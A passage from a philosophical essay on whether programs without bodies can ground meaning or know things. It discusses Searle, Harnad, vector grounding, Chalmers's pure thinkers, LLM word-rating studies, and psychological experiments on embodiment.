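The *robot reply* to Searle's Chinese room argument is that putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and moving arms would connect its symbols to the world. Searle rejected this reply, though a defender of embodiment might be expected to welcome it. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) explains that he held that the computer inside the robot is still a Chinese room. Some of the characters the man in the room receives now come from a camera, and some of those he passes out move an arm, but he can't tell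 which, and he is still matching shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes what the cameras and microphones supply as "just more Chinese".

If Searle is right, a programmed robot with a perfect human shape understands no more than a program on a server. He argues that programs are not sufficient for understanding, but he doesn't claim that bodies are necessary. He thought understanding depends on what brains do biologically, so a living brain that received its signals from a machine could presumably still understand.

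People often conflate Searle's argument with Harnad's. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts Harnad himself in a room with a Chinese dictionary, looking up input characters and returning output characters. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* concludes that the debate about the room is essentially about the grounding problem. But a defender of premise (2) can't simply use both arguments as support. Searle's answer to the robot reply is that sensors would only give the program more symbols it doesn't understand. If connecting a program to sensors does give its symbols meaning, that answer is wrong.

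Harnad responded by denying that the robot is only a symbol manipulator. Turning light into a signal is a physical process, and a man matching shapes in a room isn't doing it. This is true of eyes and cameras, but it is less clear that it helps the case for the program, which still receives numbers from the camera.

### What a list of numbers can be about

Language models do not manipulate symbols by hand-written rules, so the problem takes a slightly different form for them. Suppose someone goes through a small collection of texts and counts how often three words appear close to *sauce* and close to *vase*. Each word gets a pair of numbers, known as a vector:

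- *pasta*: (8, 1)
- *noodles*: (7, 1)
- *roses*: (1, 9)

The distance between *pasta* and *noodles* is 1, and the distance between *pasta* and *roses* is √(7² + 8²) ≈ 10.6. The two foods are close because they appear near similar words, though nobody entered the fact that both are food. A language model learns its vectors through training rather than by counting, but words used in similar ways still get similar vectors.

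Suppose someone replaces every word in the texts with an invented one, so that *pasta* becomes *blick* throughout. The numbers would not change, so it is hard to see how they could be about pasta and not just about which words occur together. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) named this difficulty and offered a solution.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a well-known story by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages without seeing what they describe, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in one castaway's place. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be found out when asked, for instance, how to build a catapult for coconuts. Language models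 now answer such questions sensibly, so this prediction looks wrong for them. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider an octopus that nobody ever catches, whose messages still *seem* to mean nothing. They try to show that this impression is mistaken in the case of language models.

They first distinguish several things people call grounding. *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word to sensory images, and *referential grounding* connects a representation to the thing it stands for. They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because linking the word "dog" to an inner picture of a dog links one representation to another and doesn't explain what makes the picture about dogs. As an example, they imagine a model that learns to predict recordings of everything people see, hear and do. It would have full sensorimotor grounding, but like a language model it would only deal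 with data that people had gathered.

On their account, an inner state refers to something if it meets two conditions.

1. It carries information about that thing. The link may be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Text gives a model links of the same indirect kind.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state *because* it carries that information. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is what kept earlier hearts in existence. A state with the function of carrying information can fail at it, and so can be wrong.

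By the first condition, even *blick* has a link to pasta, since the patterns in the altered texts still come from people who cook it. The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task is to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly argue that models can meet it because developers also train them to give accurate answers. This training keeps the inner states that help the model get the facts right, which gives those states the function of tracking the facts. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone can sometimes be enough, as with the network that formed a model of the Othello board.

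The main argument is weaker where people rate the answers, as they do in much of this training, because they reward what they *believe* is accurate. If most raters share a misconception, training favours states that reproduce it, so it is uncertain whether the states have the function of tracking the facts or the raters' opinions. The argument is stronger where a calculation or a running program decides whether an answer was right.

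Another objection is that the two conditions are too easy to meet. A commenter on a later post by Coelho Mollo and Millière (*The Vector Grounding Problem*) points out that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until their internal states guide them to success. An oven's controller would then seem to meet both conditions and have states about temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they claim only that a model's states can refer to things, and explicitly do not claim that the model understands or knows anything. But then a program whose states refer to things has not yet met premise (1). Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them that only referential grounding connects to things in the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

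Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also makes history essential to reference. If an untrained model had the same parameters as a trained one by chance, it would give the same answers, but they accept that its states would refer to nothing. Some enactivists do not treat history as essential, since they say that a bacterium formed by chance would still have standards of its own. Whoever is right, users could not tell the chance model from the trained one, which suggests that reference in this sense is not what makes a program's answers dependable.

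### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, attacks the link between thinking and sensing directly. He asks whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, not even its own body, and has no mental images. Something close to this appears in the eleventh century, when the philosopher Avicenna described a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed. (He is not quite a pure thinker, because he has senses that he isn't using.)

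Chalmers imagines an AI system without inputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that because such a system seems conceivable, it is possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. He finds that the theories that might rule it out each have a weak version and a strong one. The weak versions are plausible: *some* concepts, such as *red*, consist partly of sensory representations, and *some* thinking involves the body. Ruling out the system would require the strong versions, which extend these claims to *all* concepts or *all* thinking, and he finds the evidence for them much weaker, especially in mathematics.

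In Chalmers's view, a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or know how to ride a bicycle. It couldn't think about water or Barack Obama as such, only about whatever fits some abstract description. Being able to read and write would remove much of this limitation, though it would still grasp *red* only partially. It could learn about Obama from sentences about him, as most people do, because the name's use traces back to the man.

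If a pure thinker could know that one plus one is two, premise (2) is false. An enactivist will deny that this is really possible and ask what would make a miscalculation the pure thinker's *own* mistake. Chalmers's method puts the burden of proof on the enactivist, but that may not be fair when they disagree about what knowing is. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, even though such water is impossible. Chalmers admits that someone might discover a hidden connection between thought and sensing. He also knows of no human pure thinker, and thinks that a person born without any senses would very likely never learn to think.

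He describes his pure thinkers as conscious and leaves open whether any language model thinks. He rejects only the inference from "it has no senses" to "it doesn't think".

### How models rate words

If Chalmers is right about the limits, a system that learns from text should do well with *justice* and less well with *red*. Researchers have tested a similar prediction by giving models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people.

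*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared human ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings by four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text only, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six measured how much people experience what a word refers to through a given sense, such as smell, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a given body part, such as the feet.

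The researchers ran each model four times, with nearly the same instructions they had given the human participants. Asking how far "you" experience a word through a sense or a movement produced replies that the model had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead.

GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness had a correlation of 0.90 with the human averages, and GPT-4's had 0.93. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and people put the words in exactly the same order. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported correlations of only 0.38 and 0.58 for the feet and legs. People also disagree with one another, so the researchers checked whether each model resembled individual people about as closely as those people resembled each other. The table gives the number of scales on which it did.

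| Model | Other scales (7) | Senses (6) | Body parts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also compared how words relate to one another. They measured distances as in the *pasta*, *noodles* and *roses* example above, but used ratings instead of counts. Again, the models were closest to people on the scales that didn't concern the senses or the body. OpenAI's models did clearly worst on the motor scales, while Google's did about equally badly on the sensory and motor scales. Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results were poor because people may write less about how they move, or because knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, but their study can't show which explanation is right.

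To see what images add, they compared each model that had learned from images with the text-only model from the same company. The correlation for visual experience rose from 0.27 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-4, and the correlation for ease of imagining rose from 0.26 to 0.91. In general, the more closely a scale was related to vision in the human ratings, the more the newer model improved on it. This relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between OpenAI's two models, but only about 26% between Google's.

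This is only suggestive, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI has not published most of them. Some of the study's results also point to other causes. GPT-4 matched people on taste and GPT-3.5 did not, even though the taste ratings are almost unrelated to the visual ones. Gemini, which also learned from images, matched people on none of the senses. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that learned from text, performed about as well as GPT-4. So images probably help, but better training on text also seems to close part of the gap.

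Newer models still differ from people in another way. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract nouns. The main experiment gave each model 293 nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. For *art*, a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and motor, emotional and internal, social, and merely verbal associations. They then checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer for the same words.

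The models mostly didn't match people. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The models produced too many verbal associations and too few emotions and inner states, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and models that accept images didn't close the gap.

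Yet when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to *rate* 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best model reached 0.76, against an estimated 0.87 for people, and larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level in rating but only 32% in listing. So the models have much of the information about how people experience these concepts, but when answering freely they don't use it as people do. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may be part of the reason, since models without it were moderately closer to people.

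Neither study measures whether a model's words mean anything. A person who hears *justice* and thinks of *court* instead of a feeling of outrage has made no mistake. A model that misjudges how much people use their feet in connection with some word lacks a fact about people, much as a sighted person might be wrong about how blind people find their way. Qiu (2025) argues that concepts structured like human ones can emerge from predicting language alone, without grounding in the real world. The ratings support Chalmers's more modest claim that a learner without senses has an incomplete grasp of *some* concepts, but premise (2) requires that such a learner have no knowledge at all.

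### What a supervisor's symbols are about

The clinic's checker deals with strings of 0s and 1s, not with *red* or *feet*, and the strings reach it directly. Eyes or hands would bring it no closer to them. An engineer who wants to inspect the same strings needs a screen and another program to display them. Chalmers allows that a thinker with only text for input could still think "*this*" about the text it is receiving, and judging that this string has an odd number of 1s requires that kind of contact.

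Code and test results are similar, but a supervisor can also act on them. To test whether a line of code causes a fault, it can change the line, rerun the program and check whether the fault disappears. Goddu and colleagues hold that causal knowledge comes from such interventions, not from prediction, and the supervisor can carry them out without bodily movement.

Logs are less direct. The line "backup finished" is a report, and it is false if the program printed it before the disk had stored the last record. A supervisor that reads only the log has to rely on that report, while one that reads the copy back from the disk can check it.

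Other symbols are about things outside the computer, and for these the grounding problem returns. A record may state that a refrigerator was at 5 degrees when its thermometer had drifted and it was actually at 9. Ten thousand more readings from the same thermometer would only add more symbols, without revealing the error. A second thermometer would help, and so would a nurse who opened the door and found the shelves warm. An engineer in another city has a body but, without such a report, is no better placed than the program to detect the error. The program needs an independent source of information about the refrigerator, which it can have without a body of its own.

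Training raises a different difficulty. Suppose developers reward a supervising model whenever its verdict on a program agrees with the program's test results. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the model's inner states may well come to refer to something, but perhaps only to whether the tests pass, not to whether the program keeps the clinic's records safe. They also suggest that a model's states might track features that match no human concept, so what the model flags as a "fault" might not be quite what the staff mean by one. Giving the model a body would not fix either problem, but rewarding it according to what later happened to the records might.

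## What experiments on people show about the body's part in thought

The case for premise (2) has so far been philosophical. Psychologists have also tested whether the body takes part in human thinking. Defenders of the objection can cite many of their results, though some have held up much better than others.

### Held and Hein's kittens

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein described an experiment on ten pairs of kittens, most of which they had raised in darkness for the first two or three months. For three hours a day they put each pair into a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness while the other sat in a small gondola, which bars and chains moved along a matching path. Both kittens saw much the same stripes go by, but only the walking kitten's view changed because of its own steps.

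The walking kittens soon began to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, but the gondola kittens did not. The researchers also put each kitten on a bridge across a sheet of glass, with a floor just under the glass on one side and a drop beneath it on the other. The walking kittens always stepped off on the shallow side, while the gondola kittens seemed to choose at random. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the gondola kittens behaved normally.

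The experiment suggests that moving is how kittens learn to guide their movements by sight. This may be too strong, since Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens could learn to judge depth without walking if they had something interesting to watch. In any case, the gondola kitten had a complete body and could move its head and legs, but it lacked a link between what it did and what it then saw. A program that steers a real or simulated camera has such a link.

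### Two theories of what happens when people understand a word

Most later experiments have been on adults and language. Many test the theory of *perceptual symbols*, which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou published in 1999. In this theory, someone who uses kettles attends to their shape, the heat of the steam and the movement of pouring, and the brain keeps traces of each. Traces from many kettles combine into what Barsalou calls a *simulator*. Thinking about a kettle means using this simulator to partly re-create the seeing, feeling and pouring, with details that depend on the context. Such a simulation need not replay a past event. Ostarek and Bottini (2021) point out in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* that people can think about a dragon by combining traces of things they have encountered.

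Brain scans fit this theory. When people read "kick", areas that control the leg often become active. But Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that this activity may follow from understanding the word and not be part of its meaning. On their account, concepts are abstract symbols connected to the senses and muscles, and activity spreads along these connections. Similarly, a song's title may start the tune playing in someone's head, though they understood the title without it. Mahon and Caramazza allowed that a concept cut off from the senses might be "impoverished", but they expected it to survive.

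Both theories predict that the leg areas will become active, so showing that they do cannot decide between them.

### Sentences and handles

In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported an effect that seemed to show that people use the motor system to understand sentences. Participants read sentences that described movement towards them, such as "Art handed you the pen", or away from them, such as "You handed Art the pen". To report that a sentence made sense, they let go of one button and reached for another, either nearer to their body or further away. They let go sooner when the reach was in the same direction as the movement in the sentence. In the first experiment, with 35 people, this *action-sentence compatibility effect* was 155 milliseconds, and the average response time was about 1,766 milliseconds.

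Other researchers reported similar effects, but some could not reproduce the original one. Eighteen laboratories then tried together to reproduce it, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, recruited 1,492 people and analysed the data of 1,278. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. In the twelve laboratories that tested native English speakers, the 903 participants took the following average times, in milliseconds, to let go of the button.

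| | Reach towards the body | Reach away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about movement towards "you" | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence about movement away from "you" | 1,941 | 1,942 |

If the effect existed, the two mismatched combinations would take longer than the two matched ones. But the mismatched times (1,929 and 1,941) and the matched times (1,928 and 1,942) both add up to 3,870. The estimated effect in the statistical analysis was also almost exactly zero, and no individual laboratory found a reliable effect.

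The laboratories used a later version of the task, in which people heard the sentences and a coloured square showed them which button meant "makes sense". The original version might still produce the effect, although Morey and colleagues mention that Megan Papesh found none in two close replications of it. They conclude that their result undermines experiments of this type but doesn't settle how to interpret brain scans or quite different behavioural studies. That seems fair, but the result still matters because researchers had often cited the effect as important support for embodied theories of language.

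The effect would not have shown whether Barsalou or his critics were right even if it had been reliable. Ostarek and Bottini explain why with a similar experiment. After reading that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, people are quicker to recognise a picture of an eagle with its wings spread than one with its wings folded. They may have pictured the eagle as they read, or they may have stored the fact that its wings were spread, in whatever form the brain stores facts. Either would make the matching picture easier to recognise.

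Tucker and Ellis (1998), in *On the relations between seen objects and components of potential actions*, had people press a left or right key to report whether a pictured object was upright or upside down. People responded faster when the object's handle pointed towards the hand they had to use, although the handle's direction was irrelevant to the question. Tucker and Ellis concluded that seeing an object automatically prepares parts of the actions it makes possible, such as reaching for a pan.

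But a handle also sticks out to one side, and people are generally quicker to respond on the side where something catches their attention. Other researchers later found the effect even when people responded with their feet, which they don't use to pick up pans. *A meta-analysis of the object-based compatibility effect* (2019) combined 88 results from 2,359 participants and found a real but small effect size of about 0.1. In *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?* (2024), Warman, Clark and colleagues controlled for the side on which the handle stuck out and found no significant effect in 68 people.

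Some effects seem to depend on the language. In English, reading a word like "bird" makes people worse at identifying an unrelated shape at the top of a screen, where birds would be. Scerrati and Estes (2025), in *Words can interfere with perception at their associated locations*, note that researchers have found this effect many times in English but have failed several times to find it in Italian.

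### Keeping the eyes busy

A better way to test the two theories is to disrupt the senses or muscles and see whether understanding suffers. If Barsalou is right, it should suffer, most of all for things people know mainly through the disrupted sense. If the sensory and motor activity only follows from understanding, people should understand as well as before. Ostarek and Bottini add a third possibility, that simulation helps people understand but isn't necessary.

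In a 2017 study, Pierce Edmiston and Gary Lupyan asked people simple questions about common objects while bursts of colourful static appeared in front of them. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *A visual nudge can disrupt recall of what things look like*, the static made people worse at questions about appearance, such as whether alligators have tails, but not at other questions about the same objects, such as whether alligators live in swamps. This is good evidence that the visual system helps people recall what things look like. Edmiston's conclusion that visual processing "appears necessary" for such recall overstates the result, because the effect was not large and people still answered most of the visual questions correctly.

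Questions about appearance could prompt people to form a mental picture even if they don't need one to understand the word. In *Making It Harder to “See” Meaning*, Davis, Joergensen and colleagues (2020) therefore asked a question unrelated to appearance.

1. A participant sees four meaningless shapes and has to remember them.
2. Half a second later, with the shapes still on the screen, the participant hears a word and decides whether it names an animal.
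3. The shapes disappear. A single shape follows, and the participant decides whether it was one of the four.

The words of interest all named things that aren't animals, so the right answer for each was "no". Other students had rated, from 1 to 7, how much visual experience they had of each thing. For example, people mainly see a sunset but mainly feel a breeze.

The shapes slowed the 205 participants' answers by about 161 milliseconds on average. Each extra point of visual experience added about 8 milliseconds to this delay, even after the researchers allowed for how concrete the words were. In a second experiment, 198 people did a task with their hands instead, and the delay grew with how much people had handled the things, not with how much they had seen them. So words for visible things aren't simply easier to disrupt by any task.

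Of these experiments, this one best supports Barsalou's theory, which predicts this pattern. Mahon and Caramazza could reply that activity flows both ways between a concept and the senses, so a busy visual system might slow the use of a concept without being part of it. But they would have to explain why the delay matches people's experience so closely.

The delay is small, however. The ratings ran from 2.41 to 6.76, so the most and least visible things differed by only about 4.35 × 8 ≈ 35 milliseconds, on answers that took about a second. People could still tell animals from other things, answering correctly 98.1% of the time with the shapes and 98.8% without them.

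Interference also depends on the task. Ostarek and Huettig (2017) found that flickering visual noise hindered people more with concrete words than with abstract ones when they judged how concrete a word was, but not when they only decided whether a string of letters was a word. Visual noise also did not reliably remove the advantage for the matching picture in experiments like the one with the eagle. So people seem to use their visual systems for some kinds of understanding and not for others, which fits Ostarek and Bottini's third possibility.

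### People born without arms or hands

Premise (2) could require a typical human body, a body that can currently move, or just a body of some kind. Evidence against one of these requirements may not count against the others.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested the idea that people recognise an action by silently imitating it in their own motor system. Someone who has never had arms cannot imitate guitar playing this way. The researchers compared eight people born without normal upper limbs with 27 people of similar age who had them.

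Participants first watched silent clips of an actress miming twenty actions, such as cutting with scissors. Each clip initially lasted a third of a second and was lengthened in steps until the viewer named the action. The people without normal arms did no worse than the others, needing about 4.3 steps compared with about 4.7.

The researchers then showed actions as twelve moving dots marking the head and the main joints. Seven of the eight participants had legs, and they recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 other actions. The comparison group's medians were 14 and 17. The eighth participant, who had no legs either, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, nearly everyone recognised nearly all of them.

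Imitation seems to help when an action is hard to make out, much as lip-reading helps in a noisy room. The researchers had changed their minds: after testing the first five participants, they had concluded that people could interpret even the dots perfectly well by sight alone. The change is more notable because Caramazza co-wrote the rival to Barsalou's theory.

The group was small and varied. Four participants had no hands, but one had normally working hands just below the shoulders and could presumably imitate the finger movements of someone using scissors. Vannuscorps and Caramazza also admit that people born without arms may develop unusually good visual recognition to compensate. They think this less likely, partly because some patients who lose the ability to perform actions as adults can still recognise those actions.

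In a different task, people judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand. Most people take longer if the hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own, and psychologists took this as a sign that people imagine moving their own hand. But *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without upper limbs who was as fast and accurate as other people and also took longer over the awkward positions. So the delay is not a reliable sign that someone is imagining a movement of their own. In contrast, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born with only one hand made more errors in this task than people with two hands or people who had lost one.

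*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people whose faces have been paralysed since birth recognise expressions efficiently, although they cannot imitate them.

These cases suggest that people can recognise an action without having a typical body or ever having performed the action. But all the participants could see, most could walk, and they had watched other people's hands all their lives. Ostarek and Bottini point out that these people might simulate an action visually instead. The cases therefore don't show that people can understand actions without any simulation, let alone without a body.

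### People born blind

Sight provides a stricter test, because some properties can be perceived only by sight. Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to rate how similar verbs are in meaning, including verbs for light, such as *sparkle* and *glimmer*, and verbs for looking, such as *stare*. Ostarek and Bottini report that the two groups' ratings were extremely similar.

Blind people might understand verbs about light and looking through their other senses. The ratings mostly reflected how intense and steady the light or look was, and sounds can be intense or steady too. Knowledge of colour is much harder to explain this way, yet some people born blind know a good deal about it. Their ratings of how similar colours are can reproduce the usual colour wheel. In another study, blind participants knew that lemons tend to share a colour and that cars can be any colour.

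People born blind are less good at particular facts. In a study of knowledge about animals, they did not seem to know the animals' usual colours. They have to learn such facts from sighted people, who rarely mention the colour of an elephant. Language models' ratings of concepts were similarly uneven.

When sighted people compared colours during brain scans, activity in a visual area reflected how similar the colours were. In people born blind, activity in an area associated with language did so instead. This is some evidence against the idea that each blind person translates colours into some other experience, as a defender of simulation could suggest. John Locke gave an example of such a translation in 1690, when he wrote of a blind man who thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Scans cannot show what a person's understanding depends on, but Ostarek and Bottini reasonably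 conclude from the evidence as a whole that simulation is not strictly necessary for having a concept.

So people don't need a particular sense to know facts about what it detects. Chalmers would still say that someone born blind doesn't fully grasp *red*. The evidence doesn't suggest that knowledge is possible without a body, because blind people learn to talk by listening, touching and moving among other people, and what they know about colour comes from people who can see it.

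### Losing bodily feeling or movement

People who have never had an ability may have learned to compensate for its absence, which people who lose it as adults have had less chance to do.

Parkinson's disease makes movement slow and stiff, and many researchers have reported that patients also have trouble with words for actions. But many of these studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in more than their connection to action. Ostarek and Bottini cite a more recent preregistered study that used closely matched words and found no evidence of the problem. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., whose ability to perform actions declined over three years as areas of his brain that control movement wasted away. He still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did.

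In 1971, when Ian Waterman was 19, an illness destroyed the nerve fibres that carry touch and the sense of where his limbs are, from the neck down. His muscles still worked and he could still feel pain and temperature, but at first he couldn't control his movements. Jonathan Cole, a doctor who studied him for years, describes in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991) how Waterman learned to sit, stand and walk again by watching his limbs and thinking about every movement. If the lights went out while he was standing, he fell over.

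Waterman's case supports part of what Dreyfus said about skill, since it shows how much effort even reaching for a cup takes without the usual bodily ability. But Waterman could still move by keeping track of where his limbs were, much as the robot arms at MIT had to. He also planned his own recovery, so he could evidently still think. His case is evidence against the claim that thought needs continuous feeling from most of the body, but it doesn't show whether thought needs movement or a body with a normal history, since he could still move and his body had been normal for 19 years.

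People with *locked-in syndrome* have lost nearly all movement, usually because a stroke has damaged the brainstem. They are awake and can typically still blink or move their eyes up and down. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, could control little besides his left eyelid after a stroke in 1995. He dictated a book, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted.

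In 2008 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues tested the memory, attention and vocabulary of locked-in patients like Bauby, who answered with their eyes. Patients with damage only to the brainstem had largely normal abilities. This is strong evidence that people can know and think while barely able to move. It leaves open whether they need to have moved in the past, as Bauby had for more than forty years. An enactivist can also point out that a locked-in person's body is still alive and maintains itself, with help. Patients who cannot even move their eyes would be a more extreme test, but it is very hard to find out what they are thinking.

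A useful case would be someone who had never been able to do much with their body. Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, was blind from birth and had never used her hands, but even she could hear and feel.

### From human thought to every possible knower

Everyone in these studies had a living body, which limits what the studies can show about premise (2). Ostarek and Bottini argue that an experiment strongly supports a hypothesis only if it rules out a rival. The rival here is that something without a body could know things. To rule it out, researchers would have to show that things without bodies know nothing, which they can't do by testing people. They could test a program, but whether programs know anything is the question in dispute, and measuring people's reaction times won't settle it.

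For the same reason, the patients' cases don't refute premise (2). Bauby's book shows that he knew a great deal though he could hardly move, but not that he could have known it without a body.

Even if further experiments proved, as Barsalou claims, that human concepts consist of partly re-created seeing, feeling and moving, it wouldn't follow that all concepts must. People who learn arithmetic on an abacus often move their fingers over imaginary beads when they do sums in their heads, and some do worse if they have to keep their hands still. Finger movements seem to help them add, but adding doesn't require fingers, since other people and calculators add without them. A computationalist can also ask why a program with a camera couldn't store traces of what the camera records and recombine them later.

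A defender of premise (2) might answer that every knower we are sure of has a body that seems to shape how it thinks, and that this is unlikely to be a coincidence. This is some reason to be suspicious of bodiless knowers. But every knower we are sure of also has neurons and needs oxygen, and both affect how it thinks. To show that the body is what matters, the defender has to say what it contributes to knowing and why nothing else could contribute it.

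## What counts as a body, and whether it is part of thinking or only a cause of it

A defender of premise (2) could answer that the body is part of thinking, as baking powder is part of a scone, and not only a cause of thinking, as the oven is a cause of the scone.

Whether the body is part of thinking or only a cause of it matters because a cause can often be replaced. A scone can be baked with heat from gas or electricity. If the body only causes thinking, for example by sending signals to the brain, then cameras and cables might send the same signals to a program. Nobody denies that human thinking depends on the body in this way, so the objection to software needs a stronger claim, such as that the body is part of thinking.

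Showing that the body is part of thinking would not be enough either, since a part can have substitutes. Bakers, for example, can raise a scone with baking soda and buttermilk instead of baking powder. But philosophers have argued mostly about whether the body is a part at all.

### Coupling and the thinking pencil

The usual argument that it is a part starts from *coupling*. Two things are coupled if each affects how the other changes. In a standard model of R rabbits and F foxes, the numbers change at these rates, where a, b, c and d are fixed:

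rabbits: aR − bRF
foxes: cRF − dF

Each line contains both R and F, so nobody can predict what will happen to the rabbits without also predicting what will happen to the foxes. It is natural to treat the two as one system. As Dove reports, the philosopher Anthony Chemero treats an animal and its surroundings the same way, and Andy Clark makes a similar claim about writing. Writers often work out a thought by scribbling something, reading it back and reacting to it, and Clark counts the paper as part of the thinking. Hands and eyes interact with the brain far more constantly than paper does, so the argument should cover them too.

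Adams and Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, use the name "coupling-constitution fallacy" for concluding that something is part of a thinking process because it affects that process. *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, a reply to them, quotes their joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician.

Their serious examples include Watt's governor. Fuel burning in the engine is tightly coupled to the governor's spinning arms, but no fuel burns in the arms. Calling something a cognitive *system* doesn't mean that every part of it thinks, either. An air-conditioning system includes a thermostat, but the thermostat doesn't cool any air. Similarly, a mathematician with a pencil may be a cognitive system even though the pencil does no thinking.

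Dove replies that coupling requires more than a causal connection. The scratching sound of the pencil is causally connected to the writing, but it plays no role in the loop of scribbling and reading, so Clark doesn't have to count it as part of thinking. Dove also replies that a part of a thinking system doesn't have to think, since no single neuron thinks and neurons are parts of the brain. This second reply seems right, but it makes the claim about the body weaker than it first sounded.

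Some philosophers revise the idea of a constituent instead. *Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* argues that constitution can unfold over time, and *New mechanisms and the enactivist concept of constitution* discusses a version that includes two-way causation. That version makes it easy to show that the body is part of human thinking. But a program and its computer's cooling fans also affect each other. Heavy work heats the chips, the fans speed up, and the cooler chips can work faster. The fans would then be part of the program's processing, so this kind of constitution cannot be what software lacks.

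Adams and Aizawa deny that DVD players and ordinary digital computers think. They believe that thinking uses representations with *nonderived content*, which is content that doesn't come from anything else that already has meaning. The words in Otto's notebook fail this test because people gave them their meaning. But the test includes nothing about a body. Adams and Aizawa hold only that human thinking, as things are, happens inside the skull, and they allow that people with artificial light-sensitive cells in their eyes might one day do some of their thinking outside the living organism. So if they are right, the rest of the body is only a cause of human thought, and whether a program could think depends on whether its states can have nonderived content, which is the grounding problem.

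### Computational theories that include the body

Suppose someone hears a dog bark directly to their left. Their ears are about 20 centimetres apart, and sound travels about 343 metres per second, so the bark reaches the left ear roughly 0.2 ÷ 343 ≈ 0.0006 seconds before the right. The brain can use this delay to work out the dog's direction. In a wider head the same delay would indicate a different direction, so the method works only because it is matched to the listener's body.

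Computationalists can accept all of this. According to Robert Wilson's *wide computationalism*, the theory behind the example of multiplying on paper, some steps of a computation can take place outside the brain. The head could then be part of the computation that locates the dog. But two microphones 20 centimetres apart could play much the same role in a program's computation.

Clark's *extended functionalism* goes further, counting something as part of a mind if it plays the right role, wherever it is and whatever it is made of. Robert Rupert objects that looking up an address in a notebook is very unlike remembering it, and that we can treat the notebook as a tool, like an axe, which doesn't become part of the person who chops down a tree with it. Clark answers that the two processes are alike in function, and that the brain is "cognitively impartial" about where the work gets done. If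 Clark is right, a file in which a program kept notes would be part of the program's mind, as Otto's notebook is part of his, provided the program had a mind to extend.

Predictive processing also gives the body a role. When one of the brain's predictions fails, a person can change the prediction or act to make it come true. Someone who expects a cup to have a handle but sees none can give up the expectation or turn the cup round. Movement is part of how the brain tests its picture of the world. On this account, a program with a camera and a motor could do the same, though a critic can say that the program has no reason of its own to care whether its predictions are right.

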